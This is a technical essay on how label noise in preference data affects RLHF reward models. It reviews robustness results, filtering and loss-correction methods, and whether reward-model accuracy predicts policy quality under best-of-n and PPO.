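The best-known evidence that reward models tolerate label noise comes from Shen, Sharma and Qin's *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024). They flipped labels in four public data sets and trained reward models from four base models, the largest from the Llama 2 generation of 2023. They concluded that performance "remains unaffected by label flipping" until 30 to 40% of labels are wrong, both on held-out pairs and on RewardBench. Their figures for held-out pairs suggest less robustness than that. The table gives the share of peak accuracy that each reward model kept when 30% of the labels were wrong.

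| Training data | OPT 350M | TinyLlama 1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

Random guessing gets half the pairs right, so these ratios understate the damage. A reward model that scores 70% with the original labels would score 65% if it kept 93% of that accuracy, losing a quarter of its advantage over guessing. If it kept 78.9%, it would score 55% and lose about three quarters of that advantage.

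As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the reward models' confidence fell more visibly than their accuracy, and the probabilities they gave to the chosen answers moved toward 0.5. With 30% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The original model was probably overconfident and the noise happened to lower its confidence, so the smaller error doesn't mean the noisy model is better at judging answers.

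Accuracy also seems to decline slowly as label noise rises in a newer test. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B Llama 3.1 reward model on HelpSteer2, whose annotators rated each preference on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Their loss function trains the model to predict the level, not just the winner. To add noise, they replaced a share of the labels with a level drawn at random. Only three of the seven levels reverse a given preference, so the share of pairs reversed is much lower than the stated noise rate.

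| Labels redrawn | Preferences reversed, on average | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2 | 45.2 |

In the last row, another 43% of labels point the right way by chance and the rest are ties, so the data contain no information about preference. The first drop, from 84.3 to 80.4, may be partly due to chance. In a parallel test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels by a single level, which cannot reverse a preference. RewardBench scores in that test ranged from 80.8 to 84.6, and the model trained with every label shifted scored highest. Differences of three or four points therefore seem to arise even without reversed preferences.

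In *Two Minds Better Than One*, which is mainly about a filtering method, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained 3B Llama reward models on three data sets with 0, 20 or 40% of the labels flipped. Their results include both the flat and the steep pattern.

| Training data | Test | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Held-out HH-RLHF | 68.1 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
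| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.8 | 70.2 | 66.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 72.6 | 67.3 | 62.6 |
| Skywork 80K | RewardBench | 83.9 | 69.4 | 60.6 |

Flipping 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF lowers the reward model's RewardBench score by two points. Flipping the same share in the Skywork data lowers it by 23 points, leaving that reward model below the one trained on HH-RLHF. The more carefully curated Skywork set is much more sensitive to label noise here, although Shen and colleagues had suggested that better preference sets can tolerate more noise.

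The RewardBench results for UltraFeedback with 40% flips and for unflipped HH-RLHF are identical to two decimal places in all four categories, so one of them is probably a copying error. The high safety score fits HH-RLHF better, because harmlessness is one of that dataset's two aims, which suggests the UltraFeedback row is wrong. If the HH-RLHF row is wrong instead, the unflipped baseline for the flat pattern is unknown.

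### Why random flips can leave the order intact

If people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p and labels flip at rate e, the earlier formula for the recorded preference simplifies to

q = (1 − 2e)p + e

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Randomly flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies the majority's margin by 1 − 2e, so the recorded majority still favours the same answer as the true one as long as e is below one half. If the true probability of preferring A is p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the recorded probability q is 0.74. The log-odds, which a Bradley-Terry reward model represents as the gap between two scores, fall from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. A model that learned these probabilities perfectly would have the same accuracy as before, because it would still score A higher and accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

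This also accounts for the drift toward 0.5. q cannot exceed 1 − e, however clear the preference is, so with 40% flips the largest gap that the labels support is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Larger gaps also shrink proportionally more than smaller ones. If A beats B with log-odds of 2.20 and B beats C by the same amount, the Bradley-Terry model puts A ahead of C by 4.39. After 20% flips, the two smaller gaps are 1.05 each but the large one is only about 1.34, and no set of three scores can match all three gaps. The trained scores can only approximate them, so the sizes of score gaps become less reliable even where the order is preserved.

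The argument also assumes unlimited data, but a smaller margin takes more labels to detect. The next table gives roughly how many independent labels of the same comparison are needed for the expected majority share to be two standard errors above one half.

| True preference for A | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96 | 274 | 2,496 |
| 90% | 2 | 13 | 152 |

Preference data sets rarely contain repeated labels for the same pair, so a reward model has to pool evidence from similar pairs, and the arithmetic for repeated labels applies only loosely. For close comparisons, flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies the data needed by about 1/(1 − 2e)². At a 30% flip rate the factor is 6.25, which is like keeping only 16% of the data set.

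Shen and colleagues also found that each doubling of PKU-SafeRLHF raised held-out accuracy by an average of 2.4 to 4.7%, depending on the base model. At that rate, losing 2.6 doublings should lower accuracy by roughly 6 to 12%. The actual losses with 30% flips were 6 to 15%. On RewardBench, they found that training on 10,000 pairs often worked about as well as training on the full set. If most of a data set is redundant for a given test, random flips can destroy much of its information before the score changes.

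### Why the same flips hurt Skywork data more

Because HH-RLHF is already noisy, adding label noise should bring it closer to collapse than the Skywork data. If a quarter of its labels are wrong to begin with, flipping 20% of all labels at random raises the error rate to 35%, and flipping 40% raises it to 45%. These rates are closer to 50%, where the labels carry no signal, than the Skywork data's rates after the same treatment.

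None of these studies tests why the two sets behave so differently, so any explanation is conjecture. The most plausible is that the HH-RLHF reward model gets much of its RewardBench score from abilities the base model already had. HH-RLHF isn't aimed at reasoning, yet the reasoning score rose from 63.6 to 70.3 and then 72.5 as Zhang and colleagues flipped more of its labels. Better labels cannot have caused that rise. In the areas that HH-RLHF does cover, scores fell from 90.5 to 81.4 for chat and from 82.5 to 71.2 for safety. Accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs also fell by eight points, so the model did learn less from the labels even though its total RewardBench score stayed nearly constant.

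A comparison in the older study fits this reading. With 30% of HH-RLHF labels flipped, the base Llama 2 7B model kept 78.9% of its accuracy and the chat version kept 92.7%. The chat version had already gone through RLHF, partly on HH-RLHF, so it may have depended less on the flipped labels.

The Skywork data, by contrast, contain many pairs that resemble RewardBench, and their benefit depends on the reward model learning specific distinctions, such as the planted errors in OffsetBias. Skywork pairs also tend to have a clear winner, and flipped labels do proportionally more harm to clear comparisons. In the table above, flipping 40% of labels multiplies the number of labels needed by 26 for a 60% preference and by 68 for a 90% preference.

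Memorisation could explain why the Skywork model finishes below the HH-RLHF model, which neither of the previous points explains. A large network can fit individual wrong labels instead of averaging them out, and the Skywork set has about half as many pairs to average over as HH-RLHF. Training on equally sized random subsets of both sets, with labels flipped in the same way, would test this.

### Errors that cluster

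All the flips so far were spread evenly across pairs. Instance-dependent noise, where the error rate varies from pair to pair, can do more damage at the same overall rate. Suppose labels are wrong 10% of the time on four fifths of the pairs and 60% of the time on the remaining fifth. The overall rate is still 20%. But in that remaining fifth, a response that is truly preferred 90% of the time is recorded as preferred only 42% of the time, so the reward model learns to favor the wrong response.

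Order can reverse even if no error rate exceeds one half. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, consider single answers that annotators mark as good or bad, and allow two error rates for each answer. Let μ be the chance that a good answer gets a bad mark and ν the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. The recorded share of good marks is then

recorded share = (1 − μ − ν) × true share + ν

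When both rates equal e, this reduces to the earlier formula. If 80% of people would call one answer good, with μ = 0.4 and ν = 0, and 60% would call another good, with μ = 0 and ν = 0.2, the recorded shares are 48% and 68%, so the worse answer looks better. This could happen when annotators often mark down a blunt but correct answer and often mark up a pleasant but weaker one.

The robustness results are therefore weak evidence about data in which annotators make the same mistake on the same kind of prompt, and about how much cleaning can help. Random flips are easier for a filter to detect than systematic errors, because a randomly flipped pair contradicts most of its neighbours, while a systematic error agrees with them.

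### Filtering by the votes of ten reward models

Wang and colleagues studied the errors already present in HH-RLHF. They ranked its pairs by the average score gap between the chosen and rejected responses across their ten reward models, cut the ranking into tenths, and trained a new reward model on each tenth alone. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set. Models trained on the next two scored around 50%, and those trained on the rest learned useful preferences. The highest tenth did not produce the best model. Its training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose, which the team interpreted as a sign that the model was learning superficial patterns.

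Flipping the labels in the two lowest tenths turned those pairs into useful training data. This is evidence of mislabelling, but part of the result follows from how the team chose the groups. The lowest tenths hold the pairs that ten models trained on the whole set still ranked backwards. A model trained only on such exceptions will disagree with the majority, whether the exceptions are mistakes or legitimate minority preferences. GPT-4's low agreement with the lowest-ranked validation labels is stronger evidence, since GPT-4 did not learn from this set's ranking. Training on a tenth alone also doesn't measure how much that tenth harms a model trained on the whole set.

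The team compared several treatments on the full data set. One flipped the suspect labels. Another used label smoothing, which trains the model to give the recorded label a probability somewhat below 1 and so reduces the influence of doubtful pairs. They combined both with an adaptive margin, a term in the loss that requires a larger score gap for pairs with a clearer preference.

The measured effect of these treatments depended on the test labels. Wang and colleagues used three validation sets: one with the original labels, one with GPT-4's labels, and one with only the pairs on which both agreed. On the original labels, the untreated reward model beat the cleaned ones, though its accuracy peaked at around 4,500 training steps and then declined. On the other two sets, its accuracy fluctuated and the cleaned models did better overall. The team concluded that the untreated model had learned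 errors shared by its training and validation data.

### Two reward models that filter for each other

Training ten reward models before the real training takes a lot of compute. Filtering during training takes less. It skips the pairs with the highest loss, since a mislabelled pair usually has a high loss. This risks what Zhang and colleagues call confirmation bias. If a reward model has learned a wrong pattern, pairs that share the error have a low loss and stay in the training data, while correct pairs that contradict it drop out. Each round then strengthens the error.

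Their method, Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), trains two reward models, each of which learns from pairs that the other selected:

1. At the start of each pass through the data, one model's score gaps determine the order of the pairs. Pairs whose chosen answer leads by the most come first.
2. Both models compute the loss on every pair in the next batch.
3. Each model selects the pairs with the lowest loss. It keeps 80% of the batch if 0 or 20% of labels are flipped, and 70% if 40% are.
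4. The first model trains on the second model's selection, and the second trains on the first's.
5. After training, the developers keep whichever model does better on held-out pairs and discard the other.

Step 1 is a form of curriculum learning, which trains on easy examples before hard ones. It is meant to keep the two models at a similar level before they reach the difficult and noisy pairs. However, it partly works against the filter, because sorting puts the likely errors near the end while the filter removes the same share of every batch. As a result, the filter discards good pairs early and keeps bad ones later.

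In an ablation, the team removed parts of the method in turn, which separated the effects of sorting and filtering. All these reward models were trained on HH-RLHF and tested on RewardBench.

| Training method | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| One model filters its own data | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| Sorting only, no filter | 73.7 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
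| Two models filter for each other, no sorting | 75.1 | 74.1 | 72.3 |
| Full CRM | 77.6 | 76.2 | 74.4 |

With 40% of labels flipped, CRM scores 9.9 points above standard training and 6.8 above self-filtering. Sorting alone, which removes no pairs, gives a gain of 7.1 points, and the mutual filter adds another 2.9. Self-filtering scores lower than sorting without a filter. If self-filtering also used the sorted order, its filter lowered the score, which would fit the confirmation bias account.

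CRM's advantage comes from more than using two models. Averaging two independently trained reward models gave 68.8 on unflipped HH-RLHF, while the two CRM models scored 76.4 and 77.6 separately. Two 3B Qwen models trained together also beat a single 7B Qwen model, 77.2 to 73.0, using about 12% more computation.

The size of the gain depends on how one combines RewardBench's categories. The paper's overall scores often differ from the plain average of the four categories, which the Skywork results use. The table below compares CRM's lead over standard training on both measures. It omits UltraFeedback with 40% flips because of the duplicated row.

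| Training data | Flipped | Lead in reported overall score | Lead in plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0% | 11.1 | 5.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 20% | 10.4 | 3.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 40% | 9.9 | 1.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 20% | 3.8 | −1.0 |
| Skywork 80K | 0% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Skywork 80K | 20% | 9.4 | 6.5 |
| Skywork 80K | 40% | 8.8 | 5.3 |

With 40% of HH-RLHF labels flipped, CRM's headline gain of 9.9 points shrinks to 1.5 when the four categories are weighted equally. It gains 13.7 points in reasoning and 3.8 in chat but loses 9.2 in hard chat and 2.3 in safety. Results on other benchmarks also suggest a modest effect at that noise level. CRM leads by 3.5 and 4.0 points on the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of RMB, and by 1.3 on RM-Bench. The Skywork results are more convincing, because CRM recovers at least five points of the large loss from flipped labels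 on both the overall score and the category average. The ablation gives only overall scores for the unsorted and self-filtering variants, so it may also exaggerate the differences between them.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether high loss identifies flipped labels. With 40% of labels flipped, they took the 40% of pairs with the highest loss after training. Of those pairs, 83% had flipped labels under CRM and 78% under a standard reward model, compared with 40% expected from random selection. Discarding these pairs would leave about 11% wrong labels in the remaining data under CRM and 15% under the standard model. At least for random flips, a standard reward model therefore finds most of the flipped labels without a partner model.

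With 40% of labels flipped, CRM scored 74.4 when it dropped 30% of each batch and 69.8 when it dropped 40%, so discarding as many pairs as there were wrong labels was not the best policy. An imperfect filter that drops more pairs also loses more correct ones. Developers would need a rough estimate of the noise rate to choose how much to drop, and the team suggests relabelling a random 5% of the data to get one.

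### Correcting the loss instead of removing pairs

Another approach keeps every pair and changes the loss to allow for errors. Zhang and colleagues tested reward-model versions of two such losses, both first proposed for DPO. Conservative DPO (cDPO) is label smoothing under another name. Robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the expected effect of the flips. If ε is the assumed flip rate, it replaces the ordinary loss with

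[(1 − ε) × loss on the recorded label − ε × loss on the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips at rate ε, this equals the loss on the correct labels. The results on RewardBench were mixed.

| Training data | Flipped | Standard | cDPO loss | rDPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0% | 66.5 | 69.8 | 74.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 20% | 65.8 | 69.3 | 69.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 40% | 64.4 | 57.2 | 62.8 |
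| Skywork 80K | 0% | 83.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Skywork 80K | 20% | 69.4 | 74.8 | 73.7 |
| Skywork 80K | 40% | 60.6 | 61.7 | 57.9 |

Without added flips, both losses improve accuracy on HH-RLHF, which contains real label errors, and reduce it slightly on the cleaner Skywork data. With 20% of labels flipped, they improve accuracy on both sets. With 40% flipped, the rDPO loss does worse than no correction. This may be because, at ε = 0.4, its formula gives a weight of 3 to the recorded label and −2 to the opposite one. The loss is still correct on average, but each pair has a large effect in one direction or the other, and these effects may not average out in a finite data set.

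CleanRM extends the same correction to errors that vary from answer to answer. Noisy labels alone generally cannot reveal each answer's error rates, so the method needs a small set of labels that experts or repeated annotation have verified. It first trains an estimator that predicts μ and ν for every answer in the noisy set. Inverting the formula for the recorded share turns each label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into an estimate of the true label:

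estimate = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

When both error rates are 0.2, a good mark becomes 1.33 and a bad one becomes −0.33. These estimates average to the right value over many answers, although neither is a possible label. The method then pairs the estimates with the verified labels using optimal transport, which matches two collections so that the total difference between paired items is as small as possible. The difference is small when two answers have similar meanings and labels. The estimator adjusts its error rates to reduce the total difference, and the reward model then trains on a loss corrected with those rates.

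SelectiveRM, introduced by Pan and colleagues in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, needs no verified labels. It matches recorded labels with the reward model's predictions, again favouring matches between answers with similar meanings. The matching has to cover only a fixed fraction of the data, so the labels that are hardest to match are left out of training. In a synthetic example, lowering that fraction to 60% excluded all the noisy labels. Because the method keeps labels that fit what the reward model predicts for similar answers, it could also keep errors shared by a whole group of similar answers.

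Both methods outperform competing ways of handling noise, according to their developers. Both learn from single rated answers, so this advantage may not carry over to reward models trained on preference pairs. CleanRM's corrected loss is guaranteed to equal the clean loss on average only if the true error rates are known and μ and ν add up to less than 1 for every answer. If the two rates are equal, the second condition excludes answers that annotators mislabel more often than not, which teach a reward model the opposite of what people prefer.

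## Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

A filter or a corrected loss that raises a reward model's held-out accuracy is useful only if the more accurate model trains a better policy. RewardBench scores don't reliably predict even the scores on other tests, yet people who choose a reward model by its RewardBench rank assume that a higher score leads to a better policy.

Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, average scores on newer tests sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. Two models that score 95.1 and 95.0 on RewardBench average 70.2 and 67.0 on six other tests. The smallest second-generation Skywork model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 85.2 on RewardBench and averages 68.6 on the other six tests. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scores 94.3 on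 RewardBench but averages slightly less on the other six, at 67.4. Most of the top models are closely related, so the leaderboard contains fewer independent cases than models.

These comparisons are between accuracy tests. Finding out whether accuracy helps the policy requires optimising policies against many reward models and judging the results.

### Studies that optimised policies

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) had people vote on the finished policies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) used other reward models as judges. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) scored policies on standard tasks such as maths, coding and factual questions. The correlations below are Pearson coefficients, which run from −1 to 1.

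| Study | Reward models | Optimisation | Correlation of accuracy with policy result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 for their own tests, negative for RewardBench |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n, n = 1,280 | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.64 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-n, n = 16 | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Rough at low scores, then flat |

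Frick and colleagues selected nine popular reward models from the upper part of RewardBench. They used Llama 3.1 8B to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then built a separate preference set from each reward model's ranking of those answers. The chosen answer was the one the reward model scored highest, and the rejected answer was the one at a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for every reward model. The team then trained one policy on each set with DPO and released all nine on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from anonymous models, collecting 12,190 votes in September 2024. The RewardBench scores and results for five of the nine were as follows.

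| Reward model | RewardBench | Accuracy on problems with known answers | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias 8B | 89.0 | 64% | 1200 |
| InternLM2 20B | 90.2 | 63% | 1173 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.4 | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork 8B, first version | 92.5 | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B, first version | 93.8 | 56% | 1173 |

The two Skywork reward models scored highest on RewardBench of the reward models compared here, but the policies trained with them were no better than the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 1178 without this training. The best policy scored 1216, 43 points above the weaker Skywork policy. On the usual Arena scale, that lead corresponds to winning about 56% of votes between the two. The confidence intervals extend about ten points either way.

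The negative correlation with RewardBench comes from a narrow range of high scores and doesn't show that the benchmark fails to separate good reward models from bad ones. The correlation of 0.77 is also uncertain, because with only nine reward models a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. For accuracy on problems with known answers, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.60, which drops to 0.33 without the best reward model. The strongest predictor was accuracy on human votes from Chatbot Arena, which also supplied the final verdicts and most of the training prompts, so the test resembled the final evaluation unusually closely.

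### Reward models that differ only in their label noise

Wen and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of cleaning. They combined public preference datasets into about 112,000 pairs and trained ten Llama 3 8B reward models on them, each with a different share of labels flipped. Each model served as the gold judge for the other nine, which acted as proxies, giving 90 combinations. They measured a proxy's accuracy by its agreement with the gold judge on RewardBench's answer pairs. They scored the policy by dividing the gain in gold reward from optimising against the proxy by the gain from optimising directly against the gold judge.

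Policies trained against more accurate reward models tended to perform better, but policies trained against reward models of similar accuracy often differed considerably in performance. The Pearson correlation of 0.64 means that a linear fit on accuracy explains about 41% of the variation in PPO results. This estimate is unstable. A second comparison with the same reward models, again without a KL penalty, gave a Pearson correlation of 0.70 and a rank correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.64 and 0.61 in the first.

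The 90 combinations are also an imperfect match for data cleaning, because half of them use the reward model with noisier labels to judge the one with cleaner labels. These cases show whether agreement with some judge carries over to the policy, but a developer who cleans data wants agreement with people.

Wen and colleagues also calculated what to expect if a reward model's score were the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. If *s* is the share of the gain in proxy reward that is real, the relationship simplifies to

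accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√*s*) / π

At 70% accuracy, about 35% of the gain is real, compared with 65% at 80% accuracy and 90% at 90% accuracy. On these assumptions, a ten-point rise in accuracy would be very valuable. The best-of-n results included outliers from the curve, which the team attributed to errors other than independent noise. Mistakes that depend on an answer's length or style would be such errors, because a policy can learn to exploit them.

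### Why PPO results level off

Malik and colleagues ran PPO from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a Llama 3.1 model that their institute had fine-tuned on example answers. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3. The weakest reward models led to worse policies, but reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored about as well as the DPO version.

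That range is nearly 19 points wide, which is large compared with most gains from cleaning. Part of the flatness may arise because the team reported the best intermediate checkpoint from several hyperparameter settings. A reward model that raised quality briefly and then damaged it could therefore look as good as one that kept quality high.

Some reward models with high benchmark scores trained much worse policies than the rest. The largest drop came from starting the reward model from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, even though both families come from the same base model and differ only in their later training. Performance also dropped when a reward model trained only on Skywork data scored answers to Tulu prompts. The team found the same pattern with other benchmarks, which predicted best-of-n results well but PPO results poorly. They advise developers to reuse a top model's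 training recipe with their own policy's base model and prompts, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

### Test answers and the policy's answers

During PPO, a reward model scores only answers from the current policy, but a benchmark measures its accuracy on answers that other models wrote, often long before the policy existed. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how far these two accuracies can diverge. They trained five reward models on UltraFeedback prompts and replaced a varying share of the answer pairs with pairs sampled from the policy, a 2.8B Pythia model. ArmoRM supplied all the labels and acted as the gold judge.

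| Reward model | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs from the policy | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| 25% from the policy | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.438 |
| 50% from the policy | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| 75% from the policy | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.616 |
| All pairs from the policy | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Gold ranking with compressed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

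The first reward model is 13 points more accurate than the fifth on UltraFeedback but seven points less accurate on the policy's answers, which it would have to score during training. Testing only on UltraFeedback would therefore favor the first model. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's answers trained policies poorly and tended to make gold reward fall later in training.

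Wen and colleagues seem to contradict this. When they built tests from the policy's own answers, the rank correlation between test accuracy and PPO results rose only from 0.61 to 0.65, and the correlation with best-of-n results fell from 0.75 to 0.64. This is probably because their reward models differed through random label flips, which make a reward model less accurate on every kind of answer, so almost any set of answers can show which model is worse. Razin and colleagues instead varied which answers the reward models had learned from, which makes the choice of test answers matter a great deal.

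If a cleaning method mainly removes random errors, testing the reward model on other models' answers may be adequate. A method that discards whole types of prompt or answer could make the reward model more accurate on the remaining types but less accurate on the types the policy produces.

### Score gaps and the speed of learning

Accuracy does not depend on how far apart two scores are, but PPO and similar methods raise the probability of an answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average. Razin and colleagues therefore study reward variance, which is the variance of the reward model's scores across answers the policy generates for one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers.

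Suppose a policy gives one of three answers to a prompt. Reward model X ranks all three correctly, and reward model Y swaps the lower two.

| Answer | Probability | Gold reward | Score from X | Score from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Mediocre | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| Poor | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

Reward model X is 100% accurate and reward model Y is 67% accurate, but the reward variance is 0.00006 under X and 0.14 under Y. In the simplest kind of policy, which has a separate adjustable weight for each answer, each weight changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its score minus the average score. When this policy is trained without a KL penalty, gold reward initially rises by 0.0008 per unit of training time under X and by 0.018 under Y, which is about 22 times as fast.

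Multiplying X's scores by 50 would remove its disadvantage in this example, but rescaling is less simple in practice. Most of a reward model's range can lie between fluent answers and gibberish that the policy never writes. Its overall scale then looks normal, even though the answers the policy does write have almost equal scores. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. They also note that larger scores amplify the noise in gradients estimated from a few samples. In their preliminary experiments, scaling up the rewards did not change the trends.

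Their theorem covers language models more generally. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to both gold and proxy reward, however accurate the reward model is.

In the experiment, the compressed version of the gold judge ranked every pair correctly but raised gold reward more slowly than less accurate reward models. After one pass through the prompts, the correlation with the rise in gold reward was 0.83 for variance and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. The negative correlation is due in large part to the compressed model, which the team designed to be accurate but to raise gold reward slowly. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94, higher than either alone.

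Accuracy became more important as training continued. Gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models than under the gold judge, and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL distance. In a further test, the public reward model with the highest variance raised proxy reward the most for every policy, but it was inaccurate and the gain didn't carry over to gold reward. The best public reward model also varied by policy, so no single ranking can suit every policy.

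Some ranking errors matter more than others. A follow-up paper, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), proves for a simplified policy that wrong scores for very improbable answers barely affect training. An error can even help if it gives a low score to a common but mediocre answer that the policy would otherwise settle on. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, versions of accuracy that weight each error by its likely harm usually predicted the result of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. Correcting labels on answers the policy would never write could therefore raise benchmark accuracy and leave the policy almost unchanged.

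### Where accuracy does predict

Best-of-n avoids most of these problems. It uses only the order of the scores, so small gaps between them do no harm, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. The policy's weights also stay fixed, so its answers don't drift toward kinds that are missing from the reward model's training data.

Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models, far more than any of the PPO or DPO comparisons covered. *RM-Bench* (2024) also reports that reward models with higher scores on its test select better answers to maths and coding problems.

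Reward model accuracy predicts best-of-n results better when it is measured on prompts similar to those in the downstream test. When Wen and colleagues split RewardBench by subject, accuracy on maths had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on maths, compared with at most 0.34 for accuracy on the other subjects. Under PPO, the correlation between maths accuracy and maths results was only 0.15. They suggest that different types of prompt influence one another during PPO because they all change the same weights.

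### What accuracy can establish about cleaning

A controlled cleaning experiment keeps the base model and the source of the preference pairs fixed, which removes the mismatches that gave some high-scoring public reward models poor PPO results. A rise in accuracy in such an experiment is therefore better evidence that the policy will improve than an equal lead on a leaderboard, provided that the test labels are sound and did not come from the cleaning method.

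If developers plan to use the reward model for best-of-n on similar prompts, a clear rise in accuracy is good reason to expect better answers. For PPO or GRPO, improving a reward model from poor to adequate should help, but a few points above that level may make no measurable difference. Measuring reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers would make the prediction more reliable, and it costs much less than training a policy.

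Cleaning may have worked even if the reward model's accuracy doesn't change. Removing randomly flipped preference labels widens the gaps between the reward model's scores by different amounts, which could change how fast a policy learns without changing how many pairs the reward model ranks correctly.

Held-out accuracy is least informative about what happens under prolonged optimisation. In one of Wen and colleagues' best-of-n comparisons, gold reward barely fell as selection became stronger. In another, with a different gold judge, it fell for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first comparison. If a cleaning study reports only accuracy, readers can't tell how much prolonged optimisation against its reward model would lower gold reward.

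## Policies trained after cleaning and what changed

A few cleaning studies report the quality of the finished policy as well as reward model accuracy. Zhang and colleagues, and Pan and colleagues in two papers, filter the data or correct for bad labels, then train a reward model and run reinforcement learning against it. Yeh and Li compare many more cleaning methods but mostly use DPO instead of training a separate reward model.

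### Reward models trained on half of HH-RLHF

Before introducing their CRM filtering method, Zhang and colleagues tested whether choosing pairs by loss helps a policy. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF for several epochs and recorded the loss on every pair. They then took the half with the lowest average loss, the half with the highest, and the half whose loss varied most between epochs, which overlaps with the other two. They trained a new reward model on each half and another on the full set, then used each model to provide the reward for PPO on a 3B Llama policy.

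| Pairs used for the reward model | Helpfulness: win / tie / loss | Harmlessness: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Low-loss half ("robust") | 40.7 / 37.7 / 21.6 | 64.3 / 18.0 / 17.7 |
| Full set | 32.0 / 43.0 / 25.0 | 40.3 / 39.0 / 20.7 |
| High-loss half ("non-robust") | 20.3 / 49.7 / 30.0 | 34.0 / 46.0 / 20.0 |
| Most variable half ("ambiguous") | 25.3 / 27.3 / 47.4 | 23.3 / 58.7 / 18.0 |

The table doesn't name the opponent, but the opponent was most likely the supervised fine-tuned model from which PPO started. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues write that GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with "the SFT targets", and in their printed examples "SFT" marks answers from the supervised fine-tuned model.

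If a tie counts as half a win, the low-loss half scores 59.6% on helpfulness and 73.3% on harmlessness, compared with 53.5% and 59.8% for the full set. With 300 prompts per test, each score has a standard error of about two points. The harmlessness gain is much larger than that, but the helpfulness gain is only about twice the standard error of the difference.

A low loss means that the reward model easily predicted the recorded label. Such labels are often correct, but keeping only the low-loss half discards many correct labels on difficult pairs. If a quarter of HH-RLHF labels were wrong and all of them fell in the high-loss half, half the labels there would still be correct, so discarding it would remove one good pair for every bad one. The harmlessness results suggest that the high-loss half contains useful labels, because the policy trained with it won 34% of comparisons and lost 20%.

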